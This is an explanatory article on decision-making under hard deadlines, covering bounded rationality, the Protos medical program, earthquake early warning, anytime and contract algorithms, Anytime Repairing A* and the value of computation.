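# Decisions under hard deadlines: anytime algorithms, truncated evaluation and missing data in AI systems

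## Deadlines, limited computation and missing information

Some computer systems must choose an action by a fixed time, even if they have not finished computing or received all their data. Examples include earthquake warning systems, reactor controllers and the language models that now run laboratory experiments. Since the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers have studied this problem mainly as part of bounded rationality, the study of good decision-making by agents with limited time, computation and information. The vocabulary of deadlines comes from real-time engineering, the branch of computing in which an answer must arrive on time to count as correct.

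A patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses while the heart races. Doctors have narrowed the cause to congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, or hypovolemia, a dangerous shortage of blood volume. The main treatment for heart failure removes fluid from the body and the treatment for hypovolemia adds it, so the wrong choice can kill the patient. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge 2013, the online version of a 1991 paper) applies Protos, an experimental program for medical decisions under time pressure, to this case. Protos computed upper and lower bounds on the probability of heart failure, which converged as it ran. After 115 seconds, the lower bound crossed the threshold above which treating for heart failure is the better choice. Further computation could not change the recommendation, so the program stopped.

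Horvitz and Rutledge then modeled the patient with lower blood pressure. This changed the decay in the value of treating a real case of heart failure from e^(−0.001t) to e^(−0.008t), where t is the delay in seconds. Protos now recommended the same treatment after 30 seconds, before the bounds determined the best choice, because the expected benefit of further computation no longer exceeded the expected loss from delay. At the faster rate, the treatment retains about 79% of its value after 30 seconds and about 40% after 115 seconds.

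The program made its 30-second recommendation before it had finished working out what followed from the evidence. A decision can also be incomplete because of a missing input, a piece of data that is absent, late, out of date or unreliable at the deadline. Protos had just received a reading of the blood pressure in the patient's lungs. Without that reading, it could have computed for an hour and reached an exact probability of heart failure, but only given the rest of the evidence. The program estimates p(H | E), the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E. More computing makes the estimate more accurate for the evidence it has, but only a new observation changes E.

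Earthquake warning systems have to act on incomplete data. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) system for the West Coast, first estimates an earthquake's size and location within a few seconds. Palma (2026) reported in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* that this estimate was too high for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Northern California in June 2026, and that phones in and around Reno, more than 180 miles away, received a warning. Waiting usually brings better data, but not every estimate improves. For an earthquake in Nevada in December 2024, ShakeAlert (2024) lists a first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, with a location error of 5.1 km. Twenty seconds later, the location error had halved, but the magnitude estimate had drifted from the correct 5.7 to 5.8.

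Data can also arrive on time but be wrong. On December 4, 2025, the same system sent out an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the error to a combination of issues and mentions data from five seismometers. The system needs at least four to trigger, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, so requiring a minimum amount of data did not prevent the false alert, and faster processing would not have prevented it either. According to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026), the director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory thought the likely cause was a faulty power system at one station.

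*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) defines the time limit for urgent AI decisions as running from data acquisition to physical action, so a sensor that reports a second late leaves a second less for computing. Computation can also run out of time for reasons unrelated to how hard the problem is. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) tested a neural network for reactor control and found that it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four other busy processes shared its processor core. Giving the network real-time priority on the core fixed this.

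### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Real-time engineers classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. An answer that misses a soft deadline is still useful, but less so as the delay grows, as when a program responds slowly to a mouse click. An answer that misses a firm deadline is worthless but does no harm, as when a video player discards a frame that arrives after its successor. A deadline is hard, in the engineers' strict sense, if missing it is a system failure with serious consequences. *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2025) surveys these definitions and gives the example of a health monitor whose late analysis may lead to a death.

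Kirner (2014) draws the same distinctions as curves of utility against delay in *Ingredients for the Specification of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems*. The curve for a hard deadline drops below zero after a critical delay, and negative utility represents damage. Engineers usually set the working deadline earlier, where utility first begins to fall, so that a small overrun reduces the safety margin without causing damage. The fall can be gradual. For example, a motor with slightly mistimed fuel injection runs less efficiently and wears out faster long before it breaks.

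The terms "hard", "firm" and "soft" are not used consistently. *Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024) notes that some authors count firm tasks as soft, while others call them "non-critical hard" tasks. *Time/Utility Functions* represents the traditional hard deadline as a step function, with f(t) = 1 up to the deadline and f(t) = 0 after it. Kirner would call that curve firm. *Real Time Concepts and Terms*, a set of teaching notes from Florida State University, uses "hard" for any deadline after which a result has little or no value, and adds that missing the deadline could also lead to disaster.

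Here "hard deadline" has the broad meaning of a time after which an answer can no longer be used, however good it is. The term covers both a dropped video frame and a patient who dies because a decision came too late. The two cases are alike computationally, and how much harm follows depends largely on what the system does in place of the missing answer.

Engineers also differ on how many missed deadlines a system can tolerate. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* counts a single overrun as a failure. In *Weakly hard Real-Time Systems*, Bernat, Burns and Llamosi argue that most hard real-time systems could miss some deadlines if the misses follow a known and predictable pattern, and they propose specifying how many a system can tolerate. This seems right for a controller that corrects itself many times a second, but it helps little where each decision is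 final.

A system's fallback action is the preset action it takes when no valid answer has arrived by the deadline, and choosing a good one is a separate design problem. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, describe an AI agent that supervises the production of optical fibre and must accept a sample, reject it or keep tuning before the next process step is due. If the agent's answer is late or malformed, the system rejects the sample. If a is the agent's answer, L is the delay until it arrives and s is the time allowed, the system executes a when a is valid and L ≤ s, and executes the fallback otherwise. An answer that matches the fallback therefore does not change what the system does, however fast it arrives.

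Many systems also have an overseer, a person who is responsible for watching the system and can approve, change or stop its actions. A physician who receives a recommendation from Protos is one example. Short deadlines make this role harder. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* lists unsafe actions that happen faster than people can intervene among the failures of urgent computing.

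### From satisficing to bounded optimality

In classical decision theory, a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. This definition allows for missing inputs but not for unfinished computation. Working out the best action takes time, and *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) concludes that no perfectly rational agent can exist outside trivial environments. AI researchers long settled for programs that would eventually return the right choice, but a chess program of this kind may take 10^50 times too long to find the best move.

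The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying agents with limited time and limited ability to deliberate, and named the field bounded rationality. His agents "satisfice": they take the first option they find that meets a preset aspiration level. Someone who sells a car to the first person to offer $5,000 is satisficing. Satisficing describes a good deal of real behaviour, but Russell and Subramanian object that it did not become a general account of how to design limited agents, because researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems only while keeping the rest of the agent's design fixed. Satisficing can also fail under a hard deadline, because the agent stops only when it finds an acceptable option and may not find one in time.

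In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from a "type II" rationality that maximises expected utility after subtracting the utility lost to deliberation. In chess with a time limit for each move, a type II agent would run whichever search, of all those that fit within the limit, leads it to the best move. But choosing that search is itself a computation, often a harder one than the original problem, and it takes up some of the same limited time. Russell and Subramanian allow that Good and Simon may have had the design of whole agents in mind, in which case the objection would be much weaker, but both men wrote as if the task were to find the right deliberation for each decision.

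*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a 1987 paper put online later, considers how a system should choose among methods of reasoning. It divides the value of running a method into the benefit of better information about the problem and the drawbacks of the computation itself, such as delay or a physician's inability to follow the reasons for a recommendation. A system has what Horvitz called bounded optimality if it picks the available method, or sequence of methods, with the highest net value.

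Horvitz's example is a patient in intensive care with worsening breathing trouble. One method estimates the probability of a condition by random sampling. A cruder method leaves out less important parts of the medical model, so it is more precise early on but less precise in the long run. Under moderate time pressure, sampling has the higher net value. If the patient begins to run short of oxygen, the cruder method becomes the better choice, and if blood pressure plunges, a stored default rule that needs almost no computing can do better than both. Horvitz drew the curves of value over time by hand to illustrate the argument and measured nothing, but the ranking can reverse like this whenever the methods improve at different speeds and delay makes an answer less valuable.

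Russell and Subramanian widened the choice to entire programs and gave the idea a formal definition. Take a machine M and let L(M) be the set of all programs that can run on it. Let E be the set of environments that the machine may face, each with its probability, and let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of the events that result when program l runs on M in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

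l* = argmax V(l, M, E), with l ranging over L(M).

Perfect rationality requires f* = argmax V(f, E), where f ranges over every possible function from observations to actions. In most interesting environments, no program in L(M) can produce f* on time. For example, a chess program that tries to find the ideal move by searching every line of play to the end will run out of time and lose. But the best program in L(M), l*, must exist, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

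A deadline can make the best program different from the one that would recommend the best action. In an example with numbers from Russell and Subramanian, a machine has three decision procedures: r1 takes 2 seconds and gives answers with an average value of 0.2, r2 takes 5 seconds for a value of 0.5, and r3 takes 7 seconds for 0.7. Suppose the deadline is 6 seconds and the fallback is worth 0. Procedure r3 would recommend the best action, but a program that runs it has no answer at 6 seconds and gets 0. The best program therefore runs r2, for a value of 0.5. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for agents built from procedures like these with a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time.

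On a machine 25% faster, r3 would finish in 5.6 seconds and become the best program, even though the problem and the best action are the same. On the original machine, r2 still does better than r3 if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. r2 finishes in half of all cases and earns 0.25 on average, while r3 finishes in three cases out of ten and earns 0.21.

Bounded optimality is a demanding standard. Russell and Subramanian say they are not ready to announce the best chess program for a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory, and they offer a looser version of the standard for general use. The standard is based on a program's average performance. The best program for a machine will sometimes take a bad action, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that the designers chose the wrong program.

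Barazandeh and colleagues ran a comparison close to the three-procedure example on a language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Its fast mode answers directly, while its thinking mode can first generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text produced before the final answer. On 1,200 synthetic decisions about laboratory samples, with arrival times ignored, thinking cut the average loss against the best possible choice from 0.268 to 0.057. Most of the fast mode's loss came from requesting further work when no time remained for it, on samples that it should have accepted.

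The ranking reversed on another 1,200 decisions with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, where thinking delivered less than half the value of the fast mode even though its answers were better. The thinking answers that came too late would have gained about 0.25 each over rejecting the sample, compared with about 0.05 for those that came in time. A repeat on 300 new decisions did not reproduce the reversal, so it is less certain than the loss of the late answers. Barazandeh and colleagues also detected no gain from thinking in Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose fast mode already made good decisions, so how far the two standards diverge depends on the model as well as the deadline.

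## Algorithms that can be stopped at any moment

In Russell and Subramanian's example, procedure r3 earns nothing under a 6-second deadline because it has no answer until the seventh second. An anytime algorithm avoids this kind of loss by producing a rough answer early and improving it for as long as it runs, so a system can trade computing time for quality. For example, Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 starts from a guess of 1 and produces 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.414216. The true value is about 1.414214, so stopping after two steps gives an answer that is off by less than 0.2%.

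### Time-dependent planning and flexible computation

Dean and Boddy (1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, and the robot must identify and react to each one before it reaches the end of the belt. Longer analysis makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available for each object varies because the belt may speed up or several objects may arrive together. A classifier with a fixed running time would leave time unused when the belt is quiet and miss objects when it is busy.

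Dean and Boddy wanted algorithms that a system can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return an answer whenever they stop, and whose answers improve in a well-behaved way with time. They contrasted these with "one-shot" procedures, which produce nothing useful until they finish and don't improve their answer afterwards. One-shot procedures still do well when the available time hardly varies, or when they need only a small part of it. Anytime algorithms do better when the available time varies widely or when several events compete for the same processor. In the second case, the system must also decide how to divide processor time among the events.

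Horvitz had argued for similar methods a year earlier, in a 1987 paper. He objected that research on algorithms usually gave a computation full value if it found the solution and none if it did not. He wanted methods whose value rises with computing time and approaches that of the complete answer. He also wanted "graceful degradation", meaning that a small cut in computing time should reduce the value only slightly. An algorithm that returns a nearly worthless answer for 59 seconds and a perfect one at the sixtieth can be stopped at any time, but it does not degrade gracefully. Because computers work in discrete steps, Horvitz was willing to accept a limit on how far the value may drop for a given cut in time. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021), the online version of a 1990 report, uses "flexible" and "anytime" for the same kind of computation.

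One flexible method computes probabilities by working through possible cases one at a time. *Bounded Conditioning* (2013) describes how such a method can use the cases it has not yet considered to put limits on the answer. As a simplified example, suppose the cases examined so far have a total probability of 0.9, and those in which the patient has heart failure account for 0.6 of it. The remaining cases can add anything from 0 to 0.1, so the probability of heart failure lies between 0.6 and 0.7. Each further case narrows the range. The bounds in the Protos example narrowed similarly.

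### The travelling salesman and the quality of an answer

Zilberstein (1996) surveys the field in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* and illustrates it with the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Even 20 cities allow about 60 million billion different tours, too many to check them all. The anytime algorithm starts with a random tour, removes two random links and reconnects the tour the other way. It keeps the new tour if it is shorter and otherwise goes back to the old one. It repeats this step until it is stopped, which can happen at any time, and then returns its current tour.

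For example, take four cities at the corners of a square with sides of 1 km. A tour that uses both diagonals and two opposite sides is about 4.83 km long. Replacing the diagonals with the other two sides gives a tour of 4 km, which is the shortest possible. With more cities, the algorithm can get stuck on a tour that no single swap like this shortens, even though a shorter tour exists, so extra time does not guarantee the best answer.

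Zilberstein lists seven properties that are desirable in an anytime algorithm:

- Measurable quality: there is a precise way to determine how good an answer is.
- Recognizable quality: the program can determine this cheaply while it is running.
- Monotonicity: the answer does not get worse with more time or better input.
- Consistency: similar amounts of time on similar problems give answers of similar quality.
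- Diminishing returns: the largest improvements come early.
- Interruptibility: the algorithm can stop at any time and still give an answer.
- Preemptibility: the algorithm can pause and resume with little overhead.

The quality of a result can be measurable without being recognizable by the algorithm as it runs. A natural score for a tour is the length of the shortest possible tour divided by the length of this one. A researcher can spend a week computing the shortest tours for a hundred test problems and then score the algorithm on each. The algorithm cannot compute this score on a new problem, because it doesn't have time to find the shortest tour. It may have shortened its tour from 1,500 km to 940 km, but the shortest possible tour could be 930 km or 600 km.

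Comparisons of search algorithms often score a solution against the best one found by any of the algorithms tested. Thayer and Ruml (2010), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, divide the cost of that best solution by the cost of the current one. This score is sensible for an experiment, but it cannot be calculated until all the algorithms have finished.

The travelling-salesman program can compare the lengths of two tours and keep the shorter one, so its answer never gets worse. Dean and Boddy's robot may not be able to compare its answers this way. If it classifies an object as a bolt after one second and as a screw after two, the second label is more likely to be right, but the first may have been correct, and the robot cannot check.

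Zilberstein distinguishes three measures of quality. Certainty is how likely the answer is to be correct, as with the robot's labels. Accuracy is how close the answer is to the exact one, as with the square root or the tour. Specificity is how detailed a correct answer is. A route planner, for example, might first settle which motorways to take and later add the streets at either end. At a deadline, a tour within 10% of the shortest is certain to be usable, but a diagnosis with 90% certainty is wrong one time in ten. A partial result can have several such attributes at once, and Horvitz emphasizes in *Reasoning Under Varying and Uncertain Resource Constraints* that a system needs to identify them before it can decide how to control its computation.

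### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives the expected quality of an algorithm's answer as a function of its running time. To build one, a researcher collects many problems like those the system will face, runs the algorithm on each, records the quality of its answer at regular intervals, and averages the results for each time. The researcher does this in advance and needs only a way to measure quality. The system can then look up the quality to expect after 5 or 50 seconds of computing, even if it cannot judge the answer it has.

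Researchers often fit a curve to these averages. A common choice for quality on a scale from 0 to 1 is

Q(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

where t is the running time and λ measures how fast the algorithm improves. With this curve, the shortfall from perfect quality shrinks by the same proportion in every second. If λ is 0.1 per second, the expected quality is 0.39 after 5 seconds, 0.63 after 10, 0.86 after 20 and 0.98 after 40. The first 10 seconds add 0.63 and the next 10 add only 0.23, which is the pattern of diminishing returns. The profile of a one-shot procedure such as r3 is a single step instead.

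An expected quality of 0.8 may mean that every run reaches 0.8, or that four runs in five are perfect and the fifth is worthless. The difference matters under a hard deadline because there may be no chance to run the algorithm again. A fuller profile therefore records the whole distribution of quality at each time, rather than only the average.

A conditional performance profile also accounts for the quality of the input. A robot's route planner, for example, may work from a map made by the robot's vision system, and ten seconds of planning will produce a worse route from a rough map than from a good one. The profile therefore gives the route quality for each combination of map quality and planning time. A designer needs these profiles to predict the performance of a system built from several anytime algorithms.

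A dynamic performance profile gives the probability that a run now at quality q will reach quality q′ after a further time Δt. Suppose that every run follows the curve above from whatever quality it has reached. The expected quality after a further Δt is then 1 − (1 − q)e^(−λΔt). With λ at 0.1, a run that has reached 0.8 should reach about 0.93 after 10 more seconds, while a run that has reached only 0.3 should reach about 0.74. The ordinary profile, which ignores current quality, would make the same prediction for both. The dynamic profile works only if the program can determine, or at least estimate, the quality of its current answer.

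### Interruptible and contract algorithms

An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at an unannounced moment and still give an answer. A contract algorithm must be told its running time in advance and may give no answer if stopped sooner. *Triangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023) credits this distinction to a 1991 paper by Russell and Zilberstein. For example, a contract route planner that is told it has 10 seconds might divide the map into large squares and search all of them. If told it has 60 seconds, it would use smaller squares and find a better route, but it may have no route at all if it is stopped after 50.

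Contract algorithms are often easier to write and maintain because they can use simpler data structures, according to *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020). A system can make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it with a contract of 1 second, then restarting it with contracts of 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeping the answer from the longest finished contract. The worst time for an interruption is just before a contract ends, because the system then loses the most work.

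| Contract about to end | Time elapsed | Longest finished contract | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

In the doubling schedule, just before the contract of length 2^k ends, the elapsed time is 1 + 2 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 and the longest finished contract has length 2^(k−1). Their ratio is 4 − 1/2^(k−1), which approaches 4 but never reaches it. If the interruption comes just after a contract ends, the ratio is slightly below 2. Angelopoulos and Kamali call the worst-case ratio the acceleration ratio. A processor four times as fast could run the doubling schedule and always do at least as well as a single run on the original processor with the deadline known in advance.

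If each contract is a times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio approaches a²/(a − 1), which has its minimum of 4 at a = 2. The ratio rises to 4.5 at a = 3, because the system can lose too much time when a new contract is interrupted, and also at a = 1.5, because it spends too much time on short contracts.

No irregular schedule on a single processor can beat 4 either. Let S_i be the total length of the first i contracts, and let ρ_i = S_(i+1)/S_i be the factor by which the total grows with the next one. If the ratio never exceeds r, then S_(i+1) is at most r times the length of contract i, which is S_i − S_(i−1). Dividing by S_i gives

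ρ_i ≤ r(1 − 1/ρ_(i−1)).

When r is less than 4, the equation ρ² − rρ + r = 0 has no real solution, so the right-hand side is always smaller than ρ_(i−1). The growth factor must therefore keep falling, and it cannot settle at any value above 1. It would eventually drop below 1, which is impossible because every contract adds to the total.

How much quality is lost to the factor of 4 depends on the performance profile. On the curve above with λ = 0.1, a contract algorithm set to run for 20 seconds has an expected quality of 0.86. In the worst case, the doubling schedule can return only the result of a 5-second contract, with an expected quality of 0.39. At 60 seconds the figures are about 1.00 and 0.78. The conversion therefore loses much more quality when time is short.

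Often a system has a rough prediction of when it will be interrupted. Angelopoulos and Kamali give the example of a medical diagnostic system that doctors will probably consult shortly before a scheduled operation. If the predicted time is 60 seconds from now, the system can scale the doubling schedule so that a contract ends at exactly 60 seconds. The last three contracts then run for about 7.5, 15 and 30 seconds. Because the longest of these is 30 seconds, the ratio is 2 if the prediction is right, and it is never worse than 4 if the prediction is wrong.

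However, this gain is lost if the interruption comes slightly earlier than predicted. At 59 seconds, only the 15-second contract is finished, and the ratio is nearly 4 again. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore suggest aiming somewhat early. A system that aims for 54 seconds finishes a 27-second contract by then, so an interruption at 60 seconds gives a ratio of 2.2. The ratio stays below 2.5 for any interruption between 54 and 66 seconds. They show that some such trade-off is unavoidable when there is no limit on how wrong the prediction may be.

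A system that trusts its prediction more can also accept a higher worst-case ratio. Angelopoulos and Kamali prove that if the ratio may never exceed r, the best achievable ratio under a correct prediction is (r − √(r² − 4r))/2. Raising r from 4 to 4.5 therefore lowers the ratio under a correct prediction from 2 to 1.5. The schedule that achieves 1.5 makes each contract three times as long as the last, so the final contract takes up 40 of the 60 seconds. This tradeoff seems good if the prediction is usually exact, but poor if the interruption usually comes a few seconds earlier than predicted, before the final contract ends.

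### Anytime heuristic search

The doubling schedule keeps only the final answer of each run. For some problems, an algorithm can do better by reusing its earlier work. The best-known examples are variants of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path from a start to a goal, such as a route across a map divided into cells.

For each cell s, A* records g(s), the cost of the cheapest path it has found so far from the start to s. It also estimates the remaining cost to the goal with a heuristic h(s), often the straight-line distance, which must never exceed the true cost. At each step, A* expands the waiting cell with the lowest g(s) + h(s), meaning that it examines the cell's neighbours. When the goal has the lowest value, the path found to it is the cheapest possible.

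The search becomes faster, and the path usually somewhat worse, if it multiplies the heuristic by an inflation factor ε greater than 1. The value for each cell is then

f(s) = g(s) + ε × h(s).

This favours cells that appear close to the goal, so the search usually reaches it after far fewer expansions. The path it finds may not have the lowest possible cost, C, but its cost is at most ε × C. This bound holds because, until the search ends, some cell s on a lowest-cost path is waiting with the lowest g(s) it can have. Since h(s) is never too high, g(s) + h(s) ≤ C, so f(s) ≤ ε × C. The search ends only when no waiting cell has a lower f than the goal. At the goal h is 0, so f equals the cost of the path found, which therefore cannot exceed ε × C.

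Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun (2003) used this guarantee to build Anytime Repairing A* (ARA*). The algorithm first searches with a large ε and returns a path quickly. It then repeatedly lowers ε and searches again, each time returning a path with a tighter guarantee, until ε reaches 1 and the path is optimal. Between searches it keeps the costs it has already computed and a list of the cells whose cost has fallen since they were last expanded. The next search starts from this list, because only changes at those cells can affect the costs of their neighbours.

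Likhachev and colleagues compare ARA* with repeated A* searches on a small grid, setting ε to 2.5, then 1.5, then 1. ARA* expands 13 cells in the first search, 1 in the second and 9 in the third, for a total of 23. Three separate A* searches with the same values expand 48. A single search with ε = 1 expands 20, so on this grid ARA* finds two usable paths before the final one with only three extra expansions.

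Each answer also comes with an error bound, which many anytime algorithms cannot provide. The travelling-salesman program can calculate the length of its tour but not how much longer it is than the shortest one. ARA* guarantees that its path costs at most ε times the optimum, and it can often calculate a tighter bound. The lowest value of g(s) + h(s) among the cells it still has to process is a lower limit on the optimal cost. If the current path costs 120 and this limit is 100, the path costs at most 20% more than the optimum, even if the search used an ε of 2.5. ARA* reports whichever bound is tighter. A system can use this bound to decide whether to act on the path or continue searching.

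In an outdoor test map, a robot had to plan its position, direction and speed together, with over 20 million possible states. ARA* produced a first plan in 0.556 seconds, while the optimal plan took 11.2 seconds. The first plan was somewhat worse, but it let the robot start moving much earlier, and ARA* improved the plan to optimal on the way. In a test on a simulated robot arm with six joints, producing intermediate answers added little time. ARA* took about 5.5 minutes to reach a provably optimal solution, compared with 5.3 minutes for ordinary A*.

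However, the bound can be very loose. On a robot arm with 20 joints, ARA* had a plan of cost 657 after 90 seconds and could guarantee only that this was less than 14.9 times the optimum. The rival methods had a plan of cost 682 and a bound of 15.5. The optimum may be close to 657, so the plan may still be good, but such a loose bound gives the system little help in deciding whether to stop.

After the algorithm finds a first path, it can continue the same search unchanged, restart from the beginning with a smaller ε, or repair the earlier search. Thayer and Ruml compared all three methods on eight kinds of problem and found that repairing did best overall. On one family of grid maps, they gave each method five minutes and measured the area under its curve of quality against time, with a maximum score of 300. With the inflated form of A*, continuing scored 263, restarting 288 and repairing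 299.

This result bears on an objection to ARA*. When ARA* finds a better path to a cell it has already expanded in the current search, it waits until the next search to use it. Hansen and Zhou (2007) argued that this delay can make the returned path worse and slow progress towards the optimum. Thayer and Ruml agree that a single search may return a worse path, but on maps with many routes to each cell, expanding each cell at most once per search let the search finish after examining orders of magnitude fewer states. *Anytime Search in Dynamic Graphs* (Likhachev, Ferguson and colleagues, 2008) presents a later version of ARA* that can also repair its path when the map changes.

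### Where the approach breaks down

An algorithm that can be stopped at any time is of little use if it has nothing to return at the deadline. Thayer and Ruml tested branch and bound, which follows one line of choices to its end before trying another and keeps the best solution found. On the travelling-salesman problem, it returns an answer almost at once because every line of choices ends in a complete tour after a fixed number of steps. On their grid maps, where a path can continue indefinitely, it found no path in the first five minutes. Ordinary A*, which is not an anytime algorithm, solved each of these maps in less than two seconds.

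Triangle search, the newer anytime method from Lemons and colleagues, has a milder form of the same problem. In each round it expands one more state at every depth it has already reached and one state at a new depth. This maintains a variety of partial solutions, and the method did better than earlier anytime searches, including ARA*, in most of the tests. But it takes about 5,000 expansions to reach a depth of 100, while a search with a very accurate heuristic might need little more than 100. The pancake puzzle, in which the solver sorts a stack by flipping the top part of it, has such a heuristic. With 50 pancakes, at least one version of ARA* solved every test problem before triangle search solved any.

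The doubling schedule has the same gap at the start, because its guarantee applies only after the first contract has finished, and that contract must be long enough for the algorithm to produce something useful. Some tasks, such as finding a decryption key, have no useful partial answers. An ordinary neural network also produces no answer until its last layer has run, although designers can add earlier exits.

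A system that cannot judge the quality of its current answer has to rely on the average from the performance profile, so it treats an unusually bad run like any other. If the profile predicts a quality of 0.86 after 20 seconds, the system will stop a run that got stuck at 0.3 at the same time as a typical run and pass on its answer with the same confidence. An error bound such as the one in ARA* would reveal the difference if it were tight enough, but it requires a heuristic that never overestimates, which many tasks lack.

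The profile may also be wrong for the problem at hand. On the six-joint arm, ARA* found a first plan in about 0.05 seconds and could guarantee that it cost at most three times the optimum. Likhachev and colleagues then raised the cost of moving the joints near the base, which made the heuristic less informative. On this version, ARA* could still only guarantee a plan within 3.92 times the optimum after 30 minutes. A profile built from the first version would have been badly misleading for the second, even though the arm and the algorithm were the same.

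Published comparisons are open to the same doubt. Thayer and Ruml point out that the original tests of ARA* covered two kinds of problem in which a search rarely reaches the same state twice, while other researchers had tested mainly on problems where every sequence of choices leads to a solution. A designer could learn little from either set about how the algorithm performs on a grid map. A profile measured in seconds also depends on the machine and what else is running on it, as with the reactor-control network that had to share its processor core.

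## Deciding when to stop computing

An anytime algorithm can return an answer after one second or after ten, so a system that uses one must choose when to stop it and act. More time usually improves the answer, but the delay may reduce its value. Making this choice is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to compute, and on what, before acting.

### The value of computation

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from further computing, less the cost of the delay. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald based their theory of metareasoning on this quantity in the 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. One way to write it is

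VOC = E[max U′(a)] − max U(a) − C,

where U(a) is the current estimate of the utility of action a, U′(a) is the estimate after the computation, and C is the utility lost to the delay. Each maximum runs over the available actions, and E is the average over the possible results of the computation. The system should continue while the value of computation is positive and act once it is not.

In *Rational Metareasoning*, Liu (1999) summarizes a book chapter and lists two situations in which computing is pointless: the delay would do more harm than the computation would do good, or the same action will look best whatever the result. In the second case, the estimate of that action's value may rise or fall, but an unbiased estimate stays the same on average, so the expected benefit is zero and only the harm from the delay remains.

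*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, describes a robot that can dig for metal at one of three sites or not dig at all. Site A has gold, worth 5, with probability 1/8; site B has silver, worth 3, with probability 1/2; and site C has copper, worth 2, with probability 1/2. An empty hole is worth 0 and not digging is worth 1. Without further information, the robot should dig for silver, which has an expected utility of 1.5.

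The robot has 5 units of time for tests, which could equally be computations. The silver test takes 3 units and the copper test takes 2, and both are always right. The gold test takes 2 units and is wrong one time in 15. The best plan is to test for silver first. If the robot finds silver, testing for copper is worthless because the robot would dig for silver whatever the result. But a positive gold test would raise the expected utility of digging at site A to 3.33, slightly above the 3 for silver, so the robot should use its remaining 2 units on the gold test. If it finds no silver, it should test for copper instead.

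This plan has an expected utility of 2.28, and the gold test contributes little to it. After the robot has found silver, the test has a 17.5% chance of coming out positive, which would add 0.33, so the expected gain is about 0.06. If the extra delay reduced expected utility by more than that, the robot should dig for silver immediately.

### Weighing precision against delay

Horvitz works through this tradeoff for his intensive-care patient. As the system takes more random samples, its estimate of the probability of a condition becomes more precise. Horvitz converts this precision into value, since an imprecise probability may already be enough to choose a treatment. He then multiplies the value by a discount factor, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the patient waits. The product rises while the gain from precision outweighs the loss from delay, and then falls. The system should act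 at the peak, even though more samples would still make the estimate more precise.

For example, suppose that the value of the estimate before discounting is A(1 − e^(−λt)), where A is the most the method can achieve and λ is how fast it improves, and that the discount factor is e^(−kt). Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives the best time to act:

t = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ/k).

Suppose sampling has A = 1 and λ = 0.1 per second. Horvitz's cruder method, which simplifies the medical model, has A = 0.6 but improves ten times as fast, with λ = 1 per second. The stored default is available immediately and is worth 0.3. The table gives the highest value each method can reach and when it reaches it.

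| Discount rate k (per second) | Sampling | Cruder method | Stored default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.72 at 24 s | 0.57 at 4.6 s | 0.30 at once |
| 0.1 | 0.25 at 6.9 s | 0.43 at 2.4 s | 0.30 at once |
| 1 | 0.04 at 1.0 s | 0.15 at 0.7 s | 0.30 at once |

Sampling is the best choice while the patient is fairly stable, the cruder method is best when oxygen runs short (k = 0.1), and the default is best when blood pressure collapses (k = 1). In the two urgent cases, sampling is the wrong method no matter when it stops.

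Someone has to supply the discount rate, and Horvitz and Rutledge obtained it by asking a physician to imagine being the patient. The physician compares receiving the ordinary treatment after a delay t with a hypothetical treatment that kills painlessly with probability p and otherwise cures the illness. The value of p at which the physician has no preference between them indicates how bad the situation is at time t. If p rises from 0.020 to 0.023 over a minute, the delay is as bad as an added risk of 3,000 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death), or 50 per second.

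These judgments can greatly affect how long a system computes. In another test of Protos, the medical program from the opening example, the patient might have had a life-threatening respiratory condition that required dangerous ventilation therapy. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. When delay was treated as less harmful, it ran for 40 seconds and made the same recommendation, and its probability bounds had by then ruled out the alternative. A full analysis later agreed with the 20-second recommendation, but Horvitz and Rutledge note that this does not always happen.

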